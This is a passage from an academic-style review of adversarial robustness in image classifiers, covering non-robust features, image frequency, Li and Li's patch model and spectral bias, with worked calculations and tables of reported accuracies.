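Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that adversarial training reduces superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that the features' directions overlap and interfere. Elimadi (2026) looks for the reason in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* The paper describes non-robust features as "low-amplitude, high-frequency directions" that are predictive on clean inputs and easily disrupted by an attack, but its experiment varies amplitude and does not include frequency.

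The network compresses a list of 100 numbers into 20 and then tries to reconstruct the original list:

h = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each of the 100 numbers is a feature. The data generator draws its value at random between 0 and 1 and sets it to zero unless it exceeds a threshold S. The generator then multiplies 30 randomly chosen features, called robust, by 6.0 and the other 70, called non-robust, by 0.2. The loss is the squared reconstruction error. In adversarial training, half of the loss comes from inputs perturbed by a single gradient step, with an ℓ2 budget of 10% of the average input length. A feature counts as dropped if its column in W is shorter than 0.01.

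Elimadi tried thresholds of 0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90. At each one, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 low-amplitude features. The standard network dropped none at the two highest thresholds.

In this setting, adversarial training removes weak signals very selectively, but the difference in amplitude may be enough to explain why. At S = 0.90, an input contains on average three active robust features with values near 5.7. The average input length is then about 9.4 and the attacker's budget about 0.94, while no non-robust feature exceeds 0.2, so an attacker can overwrite any of them several times over. Leaving out a non-robust feature also adds only 1/900 as much squared error as leaving out a robust one. Elimadi notes that models can be sensitive to the ratio between the two amplitudes.

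The 100 features have no positions in an image, so image frequency is undefined for them. The data also have no classes. The network is trained to reproduce its input, so a feature can predict its own value but not a label. Elimadi calls the construction an approximation for this reason and names real networks as the next step.

In another run in the same study, all 100 features had the same distribution, so none was non-robust by design. The adversarially trained network still dropped more features than the standard one at every threshold. This complicates Elimadi's explanation, which attributes the difference to distinct classes of features, because these data contain only one class. Adversarial training can evidently reduce the number of stored features even when they are all equally strong.

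### Seven properties of a real counterpart

Part of a photograph would need seven properties, including low amplitude, to play the same role as the non-robust component in the patch model.

| Property | In the patch model | Test on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts the label | Each class has its own vector v_y | A classifier that receives only this part does better than guessing |
| It is weak relative to ε | β < ε, while α ≫ ε | A permitted perturbation can shift this part by more than its class signal |
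| It is spread over many patches | Non-robust patches far outnumber robust ones | Many small pieces of the image each carry some of the signal |
| Standard training learns it first | B becomes large while A is still small | Accuracy on this part alone rises before accuracy on the rest |
| Attacks replace it with another class's version | δ = −β·v_y + ε·v_y′ | Successful perturbations contain this part as it appears in the wrong class |
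| Adversarial training suppresses it | B stops growing and A overtakes it | Adversarially trained networks do worse on this part alone than standard ones |
| It is additive and can be moved between images | x = β·v_y + ξ | After a transfer from one image to another, the network's answer follows the transferred part |

If a part predicts the label and its class signal is weak enough for the attacker to reverse, it already meets Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful, non-robust feature. The other rows are specific to the theory. Li and Li assume that the non-robust component is additive and spread over many patches. They prove that the network learns it under standard training, that swapping the class vectors makes the network misclassify, and that adversarial training suppresses the component.

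Finding these proven outcomes in a real network would not confirm the assumptions, because other mechanisms can produce similar outcomes. One example is the dense mixtures of Allen-Zhu and Li, under which an image has no separate part to delete or move. Tests of additivity are therefore the best way to distinguish the two accounts.

Frequency does not appear in any of the rows. To show that the high-frequency component of a photograph has the same role as v_y, an experimenter would have to fix a cutoff and apply every row's test to the frequencies above it. The frequencies below the cutoff would also have to fail at least one test, or the result would not be specific to high frequencies. The same applies to texture, except that the experimenter would need a stated procedure for separating texture from shape instead of a cutoff.

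Ilyas and colleagues' theory that adversarial examples arise from useful features allows exceptions. Responding to comments on their paper, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues wrote in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had not meant to trace every adversarial example to useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that do not directly use such features. One attack that contains no features of the wrong class is therefore compatible with the theory, provided that many others contain such features.

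Transfer between networks gives indirect evidence about how common such attacks are. The perturbation in the patch model does not depend on the network, so it should also fool networks the attacker has never seen. Ilyas and colleagues trained several architectures on images perturbed using one standard network. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the most susceptible to transferred attacks. Engstrom and colleagues add that Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since they do not transfer to other networks and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful.

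The order of learning may depend on the network as well as on the images. Engstrom and colleagues raise the possibility that only certain architectures can learn the features that cause adversarial examples. A test with one architecture would then be weak evidence about others.

### Weakness at different image frequencies

An illustrative calculation shows at which frequencies a photograph's signal becomes weak relative to a common attack budget. It assumes a grey image of 32 × 32 pixels whose brightness has a standard deviation of 0.25. Power falls as 1/f² from f = 1 to f = 16 cycles per image and is zero outside this range. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031.

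Let w be one striped wave, scaled to length one. The image's coefficient along it is w · x. Goh gives the general rule for how far an attacker can shift such a linear feature, which is ε times the dual norm of w. For an ℓ∞ attacker, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values, so

largest shift = ε · Σ|wᵢ| ≈ 0.031 × 28.8 ≈ 0.90

The attacker does this by adding ε wherever the wave is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. The sum is close to 28.8 for most waves, whether their stripes are broad or fine.

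The typical size of the coefficients follows from the image's total power, which is 64 (1,024 pixels with a variance of 0.0625 each). Each octave, or doubling of frequency, contains four times as many waves as the one below it, but each wave has a quarter of the power, so each of the four octaves has a power of 16. Dividing 16 by the number of waves in an octave and taking the square root gives the typical size of a coefficient in that octave.

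| Cycles per image | Number of waves | Typical coefficient | Largest shift, whole budget on one wave | Largest shift per wave, budget spread over the octave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 9 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 2–4 | 38 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 4–8 | 151 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 8–16 | 603 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

The typical coefficient falls below 0.90 at about two cycles per image, where each pair of light and dark stripes fills half the picture. A low-pass filter with a radius of 4 badly blurs a 32 × 32 photograph, but it still keeps waves of four cycles per image.

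Because a correlation cannot exceed 1, a single wave above about two cycles cannot be a robust linear feature under this budget, however well it predicts the label. Between one and two cycles, a typical wave is robust only if its correlation with the label is above about 0.7. Nearly all frequencies are therefore weak relative to ε, so this weakness does not distinguish the high frequencies from the rest.

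The shift of 0.90 assumes that the attacker uses the whole budget on one wave. Any perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.031 × 32 ≈ 1.0, which is shared among all the waves the attacker changes. The content of each octave has a length of √16 = 4, so an attacker who spreads the budget evenly over any octave can shift each wave by at most a quarter of its typical size. Going to higher frequencies greatly helps an attacker who changes a single wave, but it does not help one who changes a whole octave, because the weaker waves at higher frequencies are also more numerous.

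A coefficient's total amplitude also differs from its class signal, because most of its variation comes from things unrelated to the class, such as lighting, pose and background. To reverse a linear feature, an attacker has to overcome only ρ · s, the feature's correlation with the label times its standard deviation. If every wave had a correlation of 0.1 with the label, the class signals in the four octaves would be 0.13, 0.065, 0.033 and 0.016. The evenly spread attack could shift the waves in every octave, including the lowest, by up to two and a half times these amounts. The frequencies at which an attack does the most damage then depend on how the correlation is distributed across them.

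Measurements of the spectrum's power exponent differ. *Image generation with shortest path diffusion* (2023) found exponents of 2.1 for CIFAR-10 and 2.05 for 64 × 64 versions of ImageNet photographs, close to the assumed 2. *Flicker-DDPM* (2026) found 2.70 ± 0.08 over all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. With an exponent of 2.7, the typical coefficients become 1.75, 0.69, 0.27 and 0.11, and the point where they fall below 0.90 moves only from 2.1 to 2.4 cycles. The steeper spectrum restores some of the high frequencies' disadvantage under a shared budget, because the evenly spread attack then reaches about 39% of the typical coefficient in the top octave, compared with 19% in the lowest.

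The calculation applies to waves that extend across the whole image, and local detail behaves differently under an ℓ∞ constraint. One example is the difference between two neighbouring pixels, divided by √2 to give the feature a length of one. About half of its variance comes from frequencies above ten cycles. With the 1/f² spectrum, its standard deviation is about 0.14, but the attacker can shift it by only 0.044 because it depends on just two pixels. This feature would survive the attack if its correlation with the label were above about 0.31. Two fixed pixels will rarely predict a class that well, since the positions of objects vary between photographs. Still, a fine pattern is not necessarily vulnerable, because how far the attacker can shift it depends on how many pixels it covers.

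### Weak directions that also predict the label

In 2019, Goh measured both the usefulness and the robustness of features for one pair of CIFAR-10 classes, trucks and frogs. The features were linear projections onto the singular vectors of the data, which are directions ordered from most to least variation. Against an ℓ2 attacker, the high-frequency features were less robust than the low-frequency ones, as expected from the falling spectrum, and they were also less useful. Features that were both useful and non-robust were "conspicuously absent" from the plot.

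Goh could construct such a feature by combining many weak ones. The recipe takes all features below a chosen level of robustness, gives each the sign of its correlation with the label, and adds them up:

f(x) = Σᵢ sign(E[y · aᵢᵀx]) · aᵢᵀx

Here aᵢ is the i-th singular vector. This applies the averaging of weak coordinates in the model of Tsipras and colleagues to photographs. It suggests that, at least for linear features, being spread out matters as much as being weak, since no single high-frequency direction in this test predicted the label well.

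The measurement covers two classes and only linear features, and a deep network can compute features that no singular vector represents. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the measurement as progress towards seeing what non-robust features look like, but left defining them precisely to future work. In 2026, *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* still stated as a condition that high-frequency directions help predict the label.

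### Li and Li's test on real datasets

Li and Li tested their theory on three image datasets, CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They measured what they call feature learning accuracy. In the patch model, this is a network's accuracy on data that keeps only one kind of feature, with zeros in place of every copy of the other kind.

Nobody knows how to delete all the robust features from a photograph, so Li and Li adapt the method behind the robustified images of Ilyas and colleagues. For each image X, they search for an image X̂ with a matching representation in a trained reference network G:

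minimise over X̂: ‖G(X̂) − G(X)‖₂

X̂ counts as a non-robust version of X if G is a standard network, and as a robust version if G is adversarially trained. Li and Li then train further networks and measure how well those networks classify each kind of image. The ℓ∞ budget is 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on non-robust versions | Accuracy on robust versions |
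|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.56% | 0.04% | 88.11% | 44.61% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 99.41% | 94.43% | 39.49% | 69.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 95.74% | 0.00% | 91.79% | 61.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 86.28% | 45.13% | 10.88% | 67.88% |
| SVHN | Standard | 96.84% | 0.16% | 73.91% | 65.38% |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 91.99% | 58.55% | 35.50% | 77.04% |

In all three datasets, standard networks did better on the non-robust versions and adversarially trained networks did better on the robust ones. The result was most striking on CIFAR-10, where standard networks classified 91.79% of the non-robust versions correctly and adversarially trained networks classified 10.88%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. These images evidently contain something that standard networks use to identify the class and adversarially trained networks do not.

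Other figures fit the theorems less well. According to the proof, standard training should leave the robust feature almost unlearned, yet standard networks classified 61.26% of the robust CIFAR-10 versions correctly. Adversarial training raised this by less than seven percentage points. On SVHN, standard networks scored only about nine points higher on the non-robust versions than on the robust ones. Adversarially trained networks kept well above 30% accuracy on the non-robust versions of MNIST and SVHN, so adversarial training only partly suppressed the non-robust features there.

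The robust versions may also contain non-robust features, which would help standard networks classify them. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, training on robust images made this way gave 2.0% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

### Why the test is circular

In this test, a standard network determines what the "non-robust" images contain, and other standard networks recognise them. An adversarially trained network determines what the "robust" images contain, and other adversarially trained networks recognise those better than standard networks do. This pattern would appear whenever networks trained in the same way come to respond to similar things. It does not require every photograph to contain a strong, sparse feature and a weak, dense one, or any particular ratio of α to β.

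The test is therefore mainly evidence about two of the seven properties: the images made from standard networks predict the label, and adversarial training reduces accuracy on them. Li and Li also tracked both accuracies during training, but the same circularity affects those curves. They did not measure how many patches carry the signal, or whether one could subtract the signal from one image and add it to another.

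Li and Li did not measure image frequency or texture either. They did not filter the images, report their spectra or separate texture from shape. The non-robust features in their illustrations of a cat and an elephant look like noise, perhaps partly because they generated these pictures with a search that started from random noise. A small perturbation can greatly change a standard network's representation, so the search can find a matching representation while leaving most of the starting noise in place.

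A second experiment tests whether attacks can replace the features of one class with those of another. Li and Li take a CIFAR-10 image X of one class and a random image X′ of another. They perturb X, within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, to bring its representation as close as possible to that of X′. They run the attack with a standard reference network and with an adversarially trained one. Li and Li then check whether a separate network assigns the perturbed image to the class of X′.

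With the standard reference network, the attack succeeded against a separate standard network in 71.41% of cases from cat to dog, 80.36% from dog to cat, 54.08% from car to plane and 76.74% from plane to car. With the adversarially trained reference network, the success rates were between 1.24% and 11.30%. Against an adversarially trained target, both versions of the attack succeeded in under 3% of cases between cars and planes, but from dog to cat the success rate was 15.16% with the standard reference network and 26.00% with the adversarially trained one.

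The high rates are good evidence that a small perturbation can carry information about a chosen class from one standard network to another. The low rates are less informative. Adversarial training makes a network's output, and presumably its representation, hard to change within the perturbation budget. An attack through such a network can then do little to the image, whether or not the image contains a separate robust component.

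Both experiments define the non-robust part by what a standard network responds to. To avoid this circularity, an experimenter would have to define that part without a trained network, for example with a fixed frequency filter, and then measure whether networks use it.

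## High-frequency information in images and when networks learn it

Fixed frequency filters can test two of the seven properties without the circularity of Li and Li's test. If a photograph's high frequencies correspond to the patch model's non-robust component, they must predict the label, and a network under standard training must learn them before the rest of the image.

### Classifying filtered photographs

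In 2019, Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and then tested it on images filtered with a circular filter of radius 12. They show eight test images for which the network classified the original and the high-frequency component correctly but misclassified the low-frequency component. To a person, the low-frequency component looks almost the same as the original, while the high-frequency component is barely visible.

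The network can evidently classify some pictures by detail that people hardly notice. Wang and colleagues chose these eight images to illustrate the point, so the images do not show how often this happens. An object detection test gives a better idea of the scale. A detector trained on full photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, had a mean average precision (a standard score for finding and naming objects) of 35.6%. It scored 27.5% on low-frequency components at radius 128 and 10.7% on the high-frequency ones.

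These tests understate how predictive a component is, because filtered images look unlike anything in the network's training data. Wang and colleagues instead trained each network on only one component of the CIFAR-10 images and tested it on the unfiltered test images.

| Radius | Coefficients in the low-frequency component | Test accuracy after training on low frequencies | Test accuracy after training on high frequencies |
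|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 61.67% | 20.02% |
| 8 | 19% | 71.54% | 9.20% |
| 12 | 43% | 75.16% | 9.97% |
| 16 | 78% | 77.14% | 12.81% |

Except at a radius of 4, the networks trained on high frequencies did little better than the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. Yet they all classified at least 93.8% of their training images correctly. That alone proves little, since a network can memorise its training images.

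Wang and colleagues conclude that the link between low frequencies and labels generalises better. Part of the gap may arise because the original test images contain frequencies that were missing from the training images. In the illustrative image of the previous section, the frequencies below 12 cycles hold about 9 times as much power as those above if the spectrum's exponent is 2, and about 26 times as much if it is 2.7. Most of the power in the test image is therefore at frequencies new to a network trained only on high frequencies, compared with a small share for a network trained only on low frequencies.

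In 2019, Yin and colleagues removed this mismatch by filtering the training and test images in the same way. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where random guessing is right 0.1% of the time. Accuracy was above 50% on images that a severe high-pass filter had made nearly invisible, and above 30% on images that a severe low-pass filter had reduced to blobs of colour. The same type of network reached 76.23% on unfiltered images.

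The high frequencies of ImageNet photographs therefore predict the label, as the non-robust component must in the patch model. Low frequencies also predict the label, so this property does not distinguish high frequencies from low ones. Yin and colleagues also found that accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones.

### Rescaled pictures and mild filters

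Published pictures of high-frequency components can mislead, because their contrast is usually much higher than in the filtered image. A high-pass filter removes the average brightness, so about half of the remaining values are negative, and most are small. To make the pictures visible, Yin and colleagues subtracted the mean X̄ of all the pixels and divided by their standard deviation s:

X_norm = (X − X̄) / s

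In the illustrative image, the pixels have a standard deviation of 0.25 before filtering. Keeping only the part above 12 cycles reduces this to about 0.08 or 0.05, depending on the exponent, so restoring the original contrast requires multiplying every value by three to five. A reader who sees outlines in the rescaled picture might not see them in the unscaled one. A pattern can therefore be called "invisible to people" because it is too faint, even if its shape would be recognisable at higher contrast.

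Rescaling also changes the strength of the high-frequency component relative to the perturbation budget. Wang and colleagues normalised the filtered images to the usual pixel scale before training. If an experimenter multiplies the high-frequency component by five and then attacks with the usual ε, the component is five times as strong relative to ε as in the original photograph. A test of robustness would have to keep the original scale or increase ε by the same factor.

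Filters with the same name can remove different amounts of an image. Yin and colleagues also trained networks with milder filters, mainly to study noise, blur and fog, and reported the networks' accuracy on clean images.

| Dataset | Filter | Coefficients kept | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 100% | 96.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | Low-pass, width 15 | 22% | 92.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | High-pass, width 31 | 94% | 93.78% |
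| ImageNet | None | 100% | 76.23% |
| ImageNet | Low-pass, width 45 | 4% | 70.82% |
| ImageNet | High-pass, width 223 | 99% | 75.00% |

Under Yin and colleagues' definition, a high-pass filter of width 31 on a 32 × 32 image removes only the average brightness and the exactly horizontal or vertical stripes. It keeps other low frequencies, such as a broad diagonal wave with one cycle in each direction, so the 93.78% in the high-pass rows is not evidence that networks can classify images from high frequencies alone. The low-pass result on ImageNet is more informative, because the lowest 4% of the coefficients were enough for 70.82% accuracy.

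### Deleting the high frequencies takes more than the usual budget

Wang and colleagues use their eight examples to argue that accuracy and robustness conflict. Suppose people give an image x and its low-frequency component x_l the same label, but the network gives them different labels. The network is then wrong on at least one of them. If the perturbation budget exceeds the distance between x and x_l, an attacker can turn one into the other, so the network cannot be both accurate and robust on this image.

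The argument is valid, but it requires a large perturbation budget. For the greyscale illustrative image, the component above 12 cycles has an ℓ2 length of about 2.6 with an exponent of 2 and about 1.5 with an exponent of 2.7. A perturbation within the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.0. By this estimate, an attacker limited to that budget cannot delete the component. The attacker may still be able to reverse the much smaller part of it that indicates the class, but the argument does not show that.

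### Medical images

Mouton and colleagues' 2026 study of medical images also compared standard networks, which can use all the features, with adversarially trained ones. On tissue slides, accuracy was 88.55% after standard training and 76.08% after adversarial training. On retinal scans, it was 82.90% and 72.60%. On the pneumonia task, the adversarially trained network reached 83.68%, only about two percentage points more than the network trained on non-robust features alone. The results were similar when they doubled the perturbation budget to 8/255.

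Mouton and colleagues did not filter the images or measure the spectra of the perturbations, so their results do not connect non-robust features to image frequency. They tested the networks on images with noise, blur and other damage, but they report only the average over all types. The noise-like pictures in their paper are saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the network's output. Such a map can look like noise even if the network responds to a broad pattern in the image.

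### Low-frequency shortcuts in texture tasks

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found that networks trained on pictures of fabric, tissue or ground surfaces rely mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies. This is unexpected because such pictures contain few objects with a recognisable outline, so fine detail should be most useful there.

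They used the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of cosine waves, and sorted the coefficients into diagonals from the slowest waves to the fastest. The first diagonal holds one coefficient per colour channel, the channel's average value. To measure how much a trained network relied on a diagonal, they removed it from the validation images and recorded the drop in accuracy. The first diagonal accounted for 28% on a ground-terrain dataset and 24% on slides of colon tissue. On CIFAR-10, the contributions were spread more evenly.

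They then removed the lowest frequencies from both the training and test images and trained new networks. On the terrain data, they did this with two optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes) and six settings of each.

| Lowest diagonals removed | Average accuracy with SGD | Average accuracy with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.0% | 69.7% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 76.1% |
| 3 | 76.1% | 76.5% |
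| 4 | 76.8% | 76.4% |
| 8 | 75.9% | 75.3% |

Removing the average colour raised accuracy by about seven percentage points, and removing more diagonals added less than one point. The networks had evidently learned something from the average colour that did not hold for new pictures. Şirin and colleagues describe the lowest frequencies as background features such as shading or camera effects. They conclude that the higher frequencies predict the label better but that networks neglect them as long as the lowest ones are available. On CIFAR-10, the same treatment raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, slightly more than the variation between runs.

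The effect appeared in ten of twelve combinations of network and texture dataset. The exceptions were two vision transformers, which process an image as separate square patches, tested on photographs of clothing. Şirin and colleagues attribute these exceptions to the strong background and body shapes in the photographs and to the transformers' greater reliance on low frequencies.

These tasks show that standard training can make little use of a component that predicts the label well. The low frequencies were also the more fragile cue in one respect. Adding artificial fog, which mainly changes low frequencies, cut accuracy by as much as 70%. This shows that a coarse cue can be unreliable, but it does not make the low frequencies non-robust features in the sense used here, because fog is a much larger change than an adversarial perturbation.

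Other work also suggests that the frequencies a network uses depend on the data. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) found that networks can classify images using specific sets of frequencies that include both low and high ones. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* found that networks trained to tell real photographs from computer-generated ones relied heavily on high frequencies, where generated images differ most from real ones.

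### Which image frequencies come first

In the patch model, standard training learns the non-robust feature first and learns little of the robust one. If the high frequencies were the non-robust feature, a network should be able to classify images by them early in training and should learn the low frequencies late or only in part.

Wang and colleagues observed something closer to the reverse when they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and repeatedly measured its accuracy on low-pass versions of the training images. After one pass through the data, the network already classified about 40% of the images correctly at a filter radius of 4, which keeps only 5% of the coefficients. They propose that networks learn the low frequencies first and add the high ones later to raise training accuracy further.

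Wang and colleagues repeated the training with randomly shuffled labels, which the network can fit only by memorising individual images. It needed 300 passes instead of 100 to reach a similar training accuracy, and it learned almost nothing that worked on the low-pass images at a radius of 4. Both runs used the same images, with the same spectra, so a built-in preference for low image frequencies, or for the strongest part of the input, should have shown up in both. The early success on low frequencies therefore depends on the link between those frequencies and the labels, as they argue. They suggest that this link reduces the loss most steeply at the start of training because people labelled the images by their visible content.

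The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of the order in which networks learn frequencies. First, the comparison tracks accuracy on low-pass images but not on high-pass ones, and low-pass images are closer to the training images. In the illustrative image, frequencies up to 4 cycles hold half of the power with an exponent of 2 and nearly three quarters with an exponent of 2.7. Second, Wang and colleagues used the optimiser Adam. When they compared five optimisers, only plain stochastic gradient descent led networks to rely markedly more on high frequencies. The patch model assumes plain gradient descent, so the order might be less clear under that model's conditions.

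The result counts against the claim that networks learn high-frequency features first, but even a clear result would not refute the patch model itself. By the calculation in the previous section, nearly every wave above about two cycles is weak relative to an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A low-pass image at a radius of 4 includes many of these waves, so the features a network learns in its first pass may already be non-robust.

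### The frequency principle

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, found that networks fit the low frequencies of a function before the high ones, which they call spectral bias. Xu and colleagues described the same pattern as the frequency principle in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018). Because both results concern the frequencies of the function a network learns rather than those of the images, they do not settle whether networks learn low-frequency image information first.

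The main experiment of Rahaman and colleagues contains no images. The input is a single number z between 0 and 1, and the network has to reproduce a sum of ten waves:

λ(z) = Σᵢ Aᵢ · sin(2πkᵢz + φᵢ), with frequencies kᵢ = 5, 10, …, 50

The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the amplitudes Aᵢ rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. One proposed reason is that a rapidly varying function needs large weights, and gradient descent can increase the weights only gradually.

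The result about amplitude does not directly apply to the patch model, although α and β are also amplitudes, because Aᵢ measures how strongly a wave contributes to the desired output, while α and β measure how strongly a feature appears in the input. Rahaman and colleagues also report that low frequencies are more robust, meaning that random changes to the network's weights disturb the low frequencies of its output less. This finding does not show how the network responds to adversarial changes to an image.

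Their experiment with handwritten digits uses images, but its frequencies still describe the function. They took two classes of digit and added a wave to the target output τ₀:

τ(x) = τ₀(x) + β · sin(k‖x‖)

Here β sets the strength of the disturbance, and ‖x‖ is the ℓ2 length of the image. A slow wave (small k) spoiled the network's performance on new digits, but a fast wave hardly affected the best performance during training, because the network learned the digits before it began to fit the wave. The disturbance depends on the image only through its length, which is the same whether the image's power lies in broad shapes or in fine grain, so a high k is compatible with any image frequencies.

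Xu and colleagues reduced each image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 to one number, its projection onto the first principal component, the direction along which the images vary most. They treated the network's output as a function of this number and computed its Fourier transform. In both a fully connected and a convolutional network, the error at low frequencies disappeared first. Because photographs have most of their power at low image frequencies, the first principal component is typically a broad pattern, close to an overall brightening. Even high function frequencies along it therefore involve mainly low image frequencies.

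*Frequency Principle* adds a second method for whole datasets, which filters the target function instead of projecting the images. The filter averages the outputs for images that lie close together, without blurring the images themselves.

The order in which networks learn function frequencies is not completely fixed either. Rahaman and colleagues show that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on a more complicated surface in the input space. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that, on ImageNet, networks learn higher-frequency functions for classes with more varied images.

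### How amplitude connects the two kinds of frequency

Function frequency can still affect the order in which a network learns image frequencies, because it depends on the amplitude of the waves that distinguish the classes. Suppose two classes differ only in one wave, whose average coefficient is +m in one class and −m in the other. A classifier must change its answer over a distance of 2m. If that change counts as half a cycle, the classifier's function frequency is about 1/(4m).

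In the previous section, a correlation of 0.1 with the label gave class signals of 0.13 for waves of one to two cycles and 0.016 for waves of eight to sixteen. Classifiers that use these waves then have function frequencies of about 1.9 and 15, respectively. By the frequency principle, the network should learn to use the broad wave first. But the function frequencies differ only because the waves differ in amplitude. If the fine wave were eight times stronger in every image, both classifiers would have the same function frequency, although the image frequencies would not have changed.

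Amplitude affects the speed of learning even in linear regression. With gradient descent, the error along a direction in which the data have variance v is multiplied by 1 − ηv at each step, where η is the step size, so the number of steps needed is roughly proportional to 1/v. Waves in the top octave of the illustrative image have about 1/64 of the variance of those in the lowest, so learning them separately takes about 64 times as long. *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) studies this kind of preference for high-variance directions and its relation to spectral bias. It tests deep networks on CIFAR-10 images that keep only their leading principal components.

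Wang and colleagues' results with batch normalisation fit this explanation. This technique rescales the signals inside a network during training so that they have a similar average and spread. Networks with batch normalisation used both low and high frequencies more. Wang and colleagues suggest that rescaling helps the network pick up high frequencies despite their small magnitude. When they trained on low frequencies alone, the benefit shrank, and it was smallest at a radius of 4. If small amplitude makes high frequencies harder to pick up, the benefit should shrink in this case, because few weak signals remain to be rescaled.

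### Whether large numbers can make up for low amplitude

High-frequency components resemble the patch model's non-robust features in that each is weak but there are many of them. Whether their number makes up for their weakness depends on how a feature's strength enters the learning rule.

The table makes a rough comparison using the illustrative image, which has a 1/f² spectrum and in which every wave again has a correlation of 0.1 with the label. For a linear classifier, the first training step gives each wave a weight proportional to its class signal m, so the wave's effect on the output is proportional to m². In the patch model, early growth depends on the cube of the strength. The last column shows a linear classifier trained to its best accuracy, where every wave has the same influence if the waves vary independently within each class. The three columns on the right are relative to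 the lowest octave.

| Cycles per image | Number of waves | Class signal of each wave | First linear step (sum of m²) | Patch-model growth (sum of m³) | Best linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 9 | 0.13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2–4 | 38 | 0.065 | 1 | 1/2 | 4 |
| 4–8 | 151 | 0.033 | 1 | 1/4 | 17 |
| 8–16 | 603 | 0.016 | 1 | 1/8 | 67 |

With squares, the larger number of high-frequency waves exactly offsets their weakness at the start of training, but with cubes the lowest octave leads by a factor of eight. Li and Li's proofs need an exponent of at least 3, so a 1/f² spectrum favours low frequencies under the rule that is supposed to favour non-robust components. To match the lowest octave, waves in the top octave would need to be twice as correlated with the label, or almost four times if the spectrum's exponent is 2.7. In Goh's measurements on trucks and frogs, however, the high-frequency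 directions were less useful than the low-frequency ones.

The last column shows why high frequencies might still matter later in training. A linear classifier that trains for long enough can combine hundreds of weak signals into a strong one, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. This would fit Wang and colleagues' account, in which networks learn high frequencies second, but not the patch model, where the features that come second hardly develop at all.

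Treating waves as patches is only an analogy, because a convolutional filter looks at small regions and the network reuses it across the image. Counting patches applies the density condition more literally. A 32 × 32 image divides into 64 patches of 4 × 4 pixels. If one patch holds a robust feature and the other 63 hold non-robust ones, the non-robust features grow faster as long as the robust feature is less than about 4.0 times as strong as each non-robust one (the cube root of 63). For a striped texture whose position varies at random between patches, the limit falls to about 2.4. A 224 × 224 image has 3,136 such patches, which raises the two limits to about 14.6 and 8.7. In large images, non-robust features can therefore be much weaker and still grow faster, because there are more of them.

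Şirin and colleagues' measurements at several resolutions are compatible with this. When they reduced the terrain pictures from 224 to 112 and then to 56 pixels a side, the contribution of the lowest frequency rose from 28% to 41% and then 47%. On the tissue slides it rose from 24% to 33% and then 35%. Smaller images have fewer places for a weak signal to repeat, but they also lose fine detail, so having fewer places may not be the cause. Şirin and colleagues report that their networks learned either from a few strong low frequencies or from many high ones, and that even at full resolution they used the high frequencies only after the experimenters had removed the low ones.

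They explain this with gradient starvation: once one feature fits the labels, little error remains to drive the learning of other features. The patch model relies on the same mechanism, but its numerous weak features reduce the loss first, whereas in the texture tasks the few strong features did.

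## Which frequencies adversarial perturbations use

In the patch model, an attack removes the true class's non-robust feature and adds a wrong class's, so the perturbation contains only non-robust features. If photographs work the same way, perturbations that fool standard networks should have the same frequencies as the photographs' non-robust components.

### Three ways to measure a perturbation's frequencies

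To compute an average spectrum, researchers attack many test images, take the Fourier transform of each perturbation and average the amplitudes. The spectrum shows where the perturbations have most of their power, but not which part of them fools the network. It also needs a baseline, because a perturbation can have far more of its power at high frequencies than a photograph does, even if that power is spread evenly over all frequencies. On a 32 × 32 image, random pixel noise has about 57% of its power above 12 cycles, compared with 10% or less for the illustrative photograph of the earlier sections. Averaging amplitudes also discards the phases, which determine where the light and dark stripes fall. A cat pattern and a dog pattern can have the same amplitudes, so the spectrum cannot show whether an attack adds features of the wrong class.

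A band-limited attack searches only for perturbations within a chosen range of frequencies. If it succeeds, the network is vulnerable in that range, although an unrestricted attack might not use those frequencies. Bands that contain more waves also give the attacker more freedom.

Experimenters can also filter a finished perturbation, add what remains to the image and check whether the network still makes a mistake. This shows which part of a real attack causes the mistake. However, two parts may cause a mistake only when combined, and one part may have a larger effect simply because it has more power.

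### Images built from standard and robust networks

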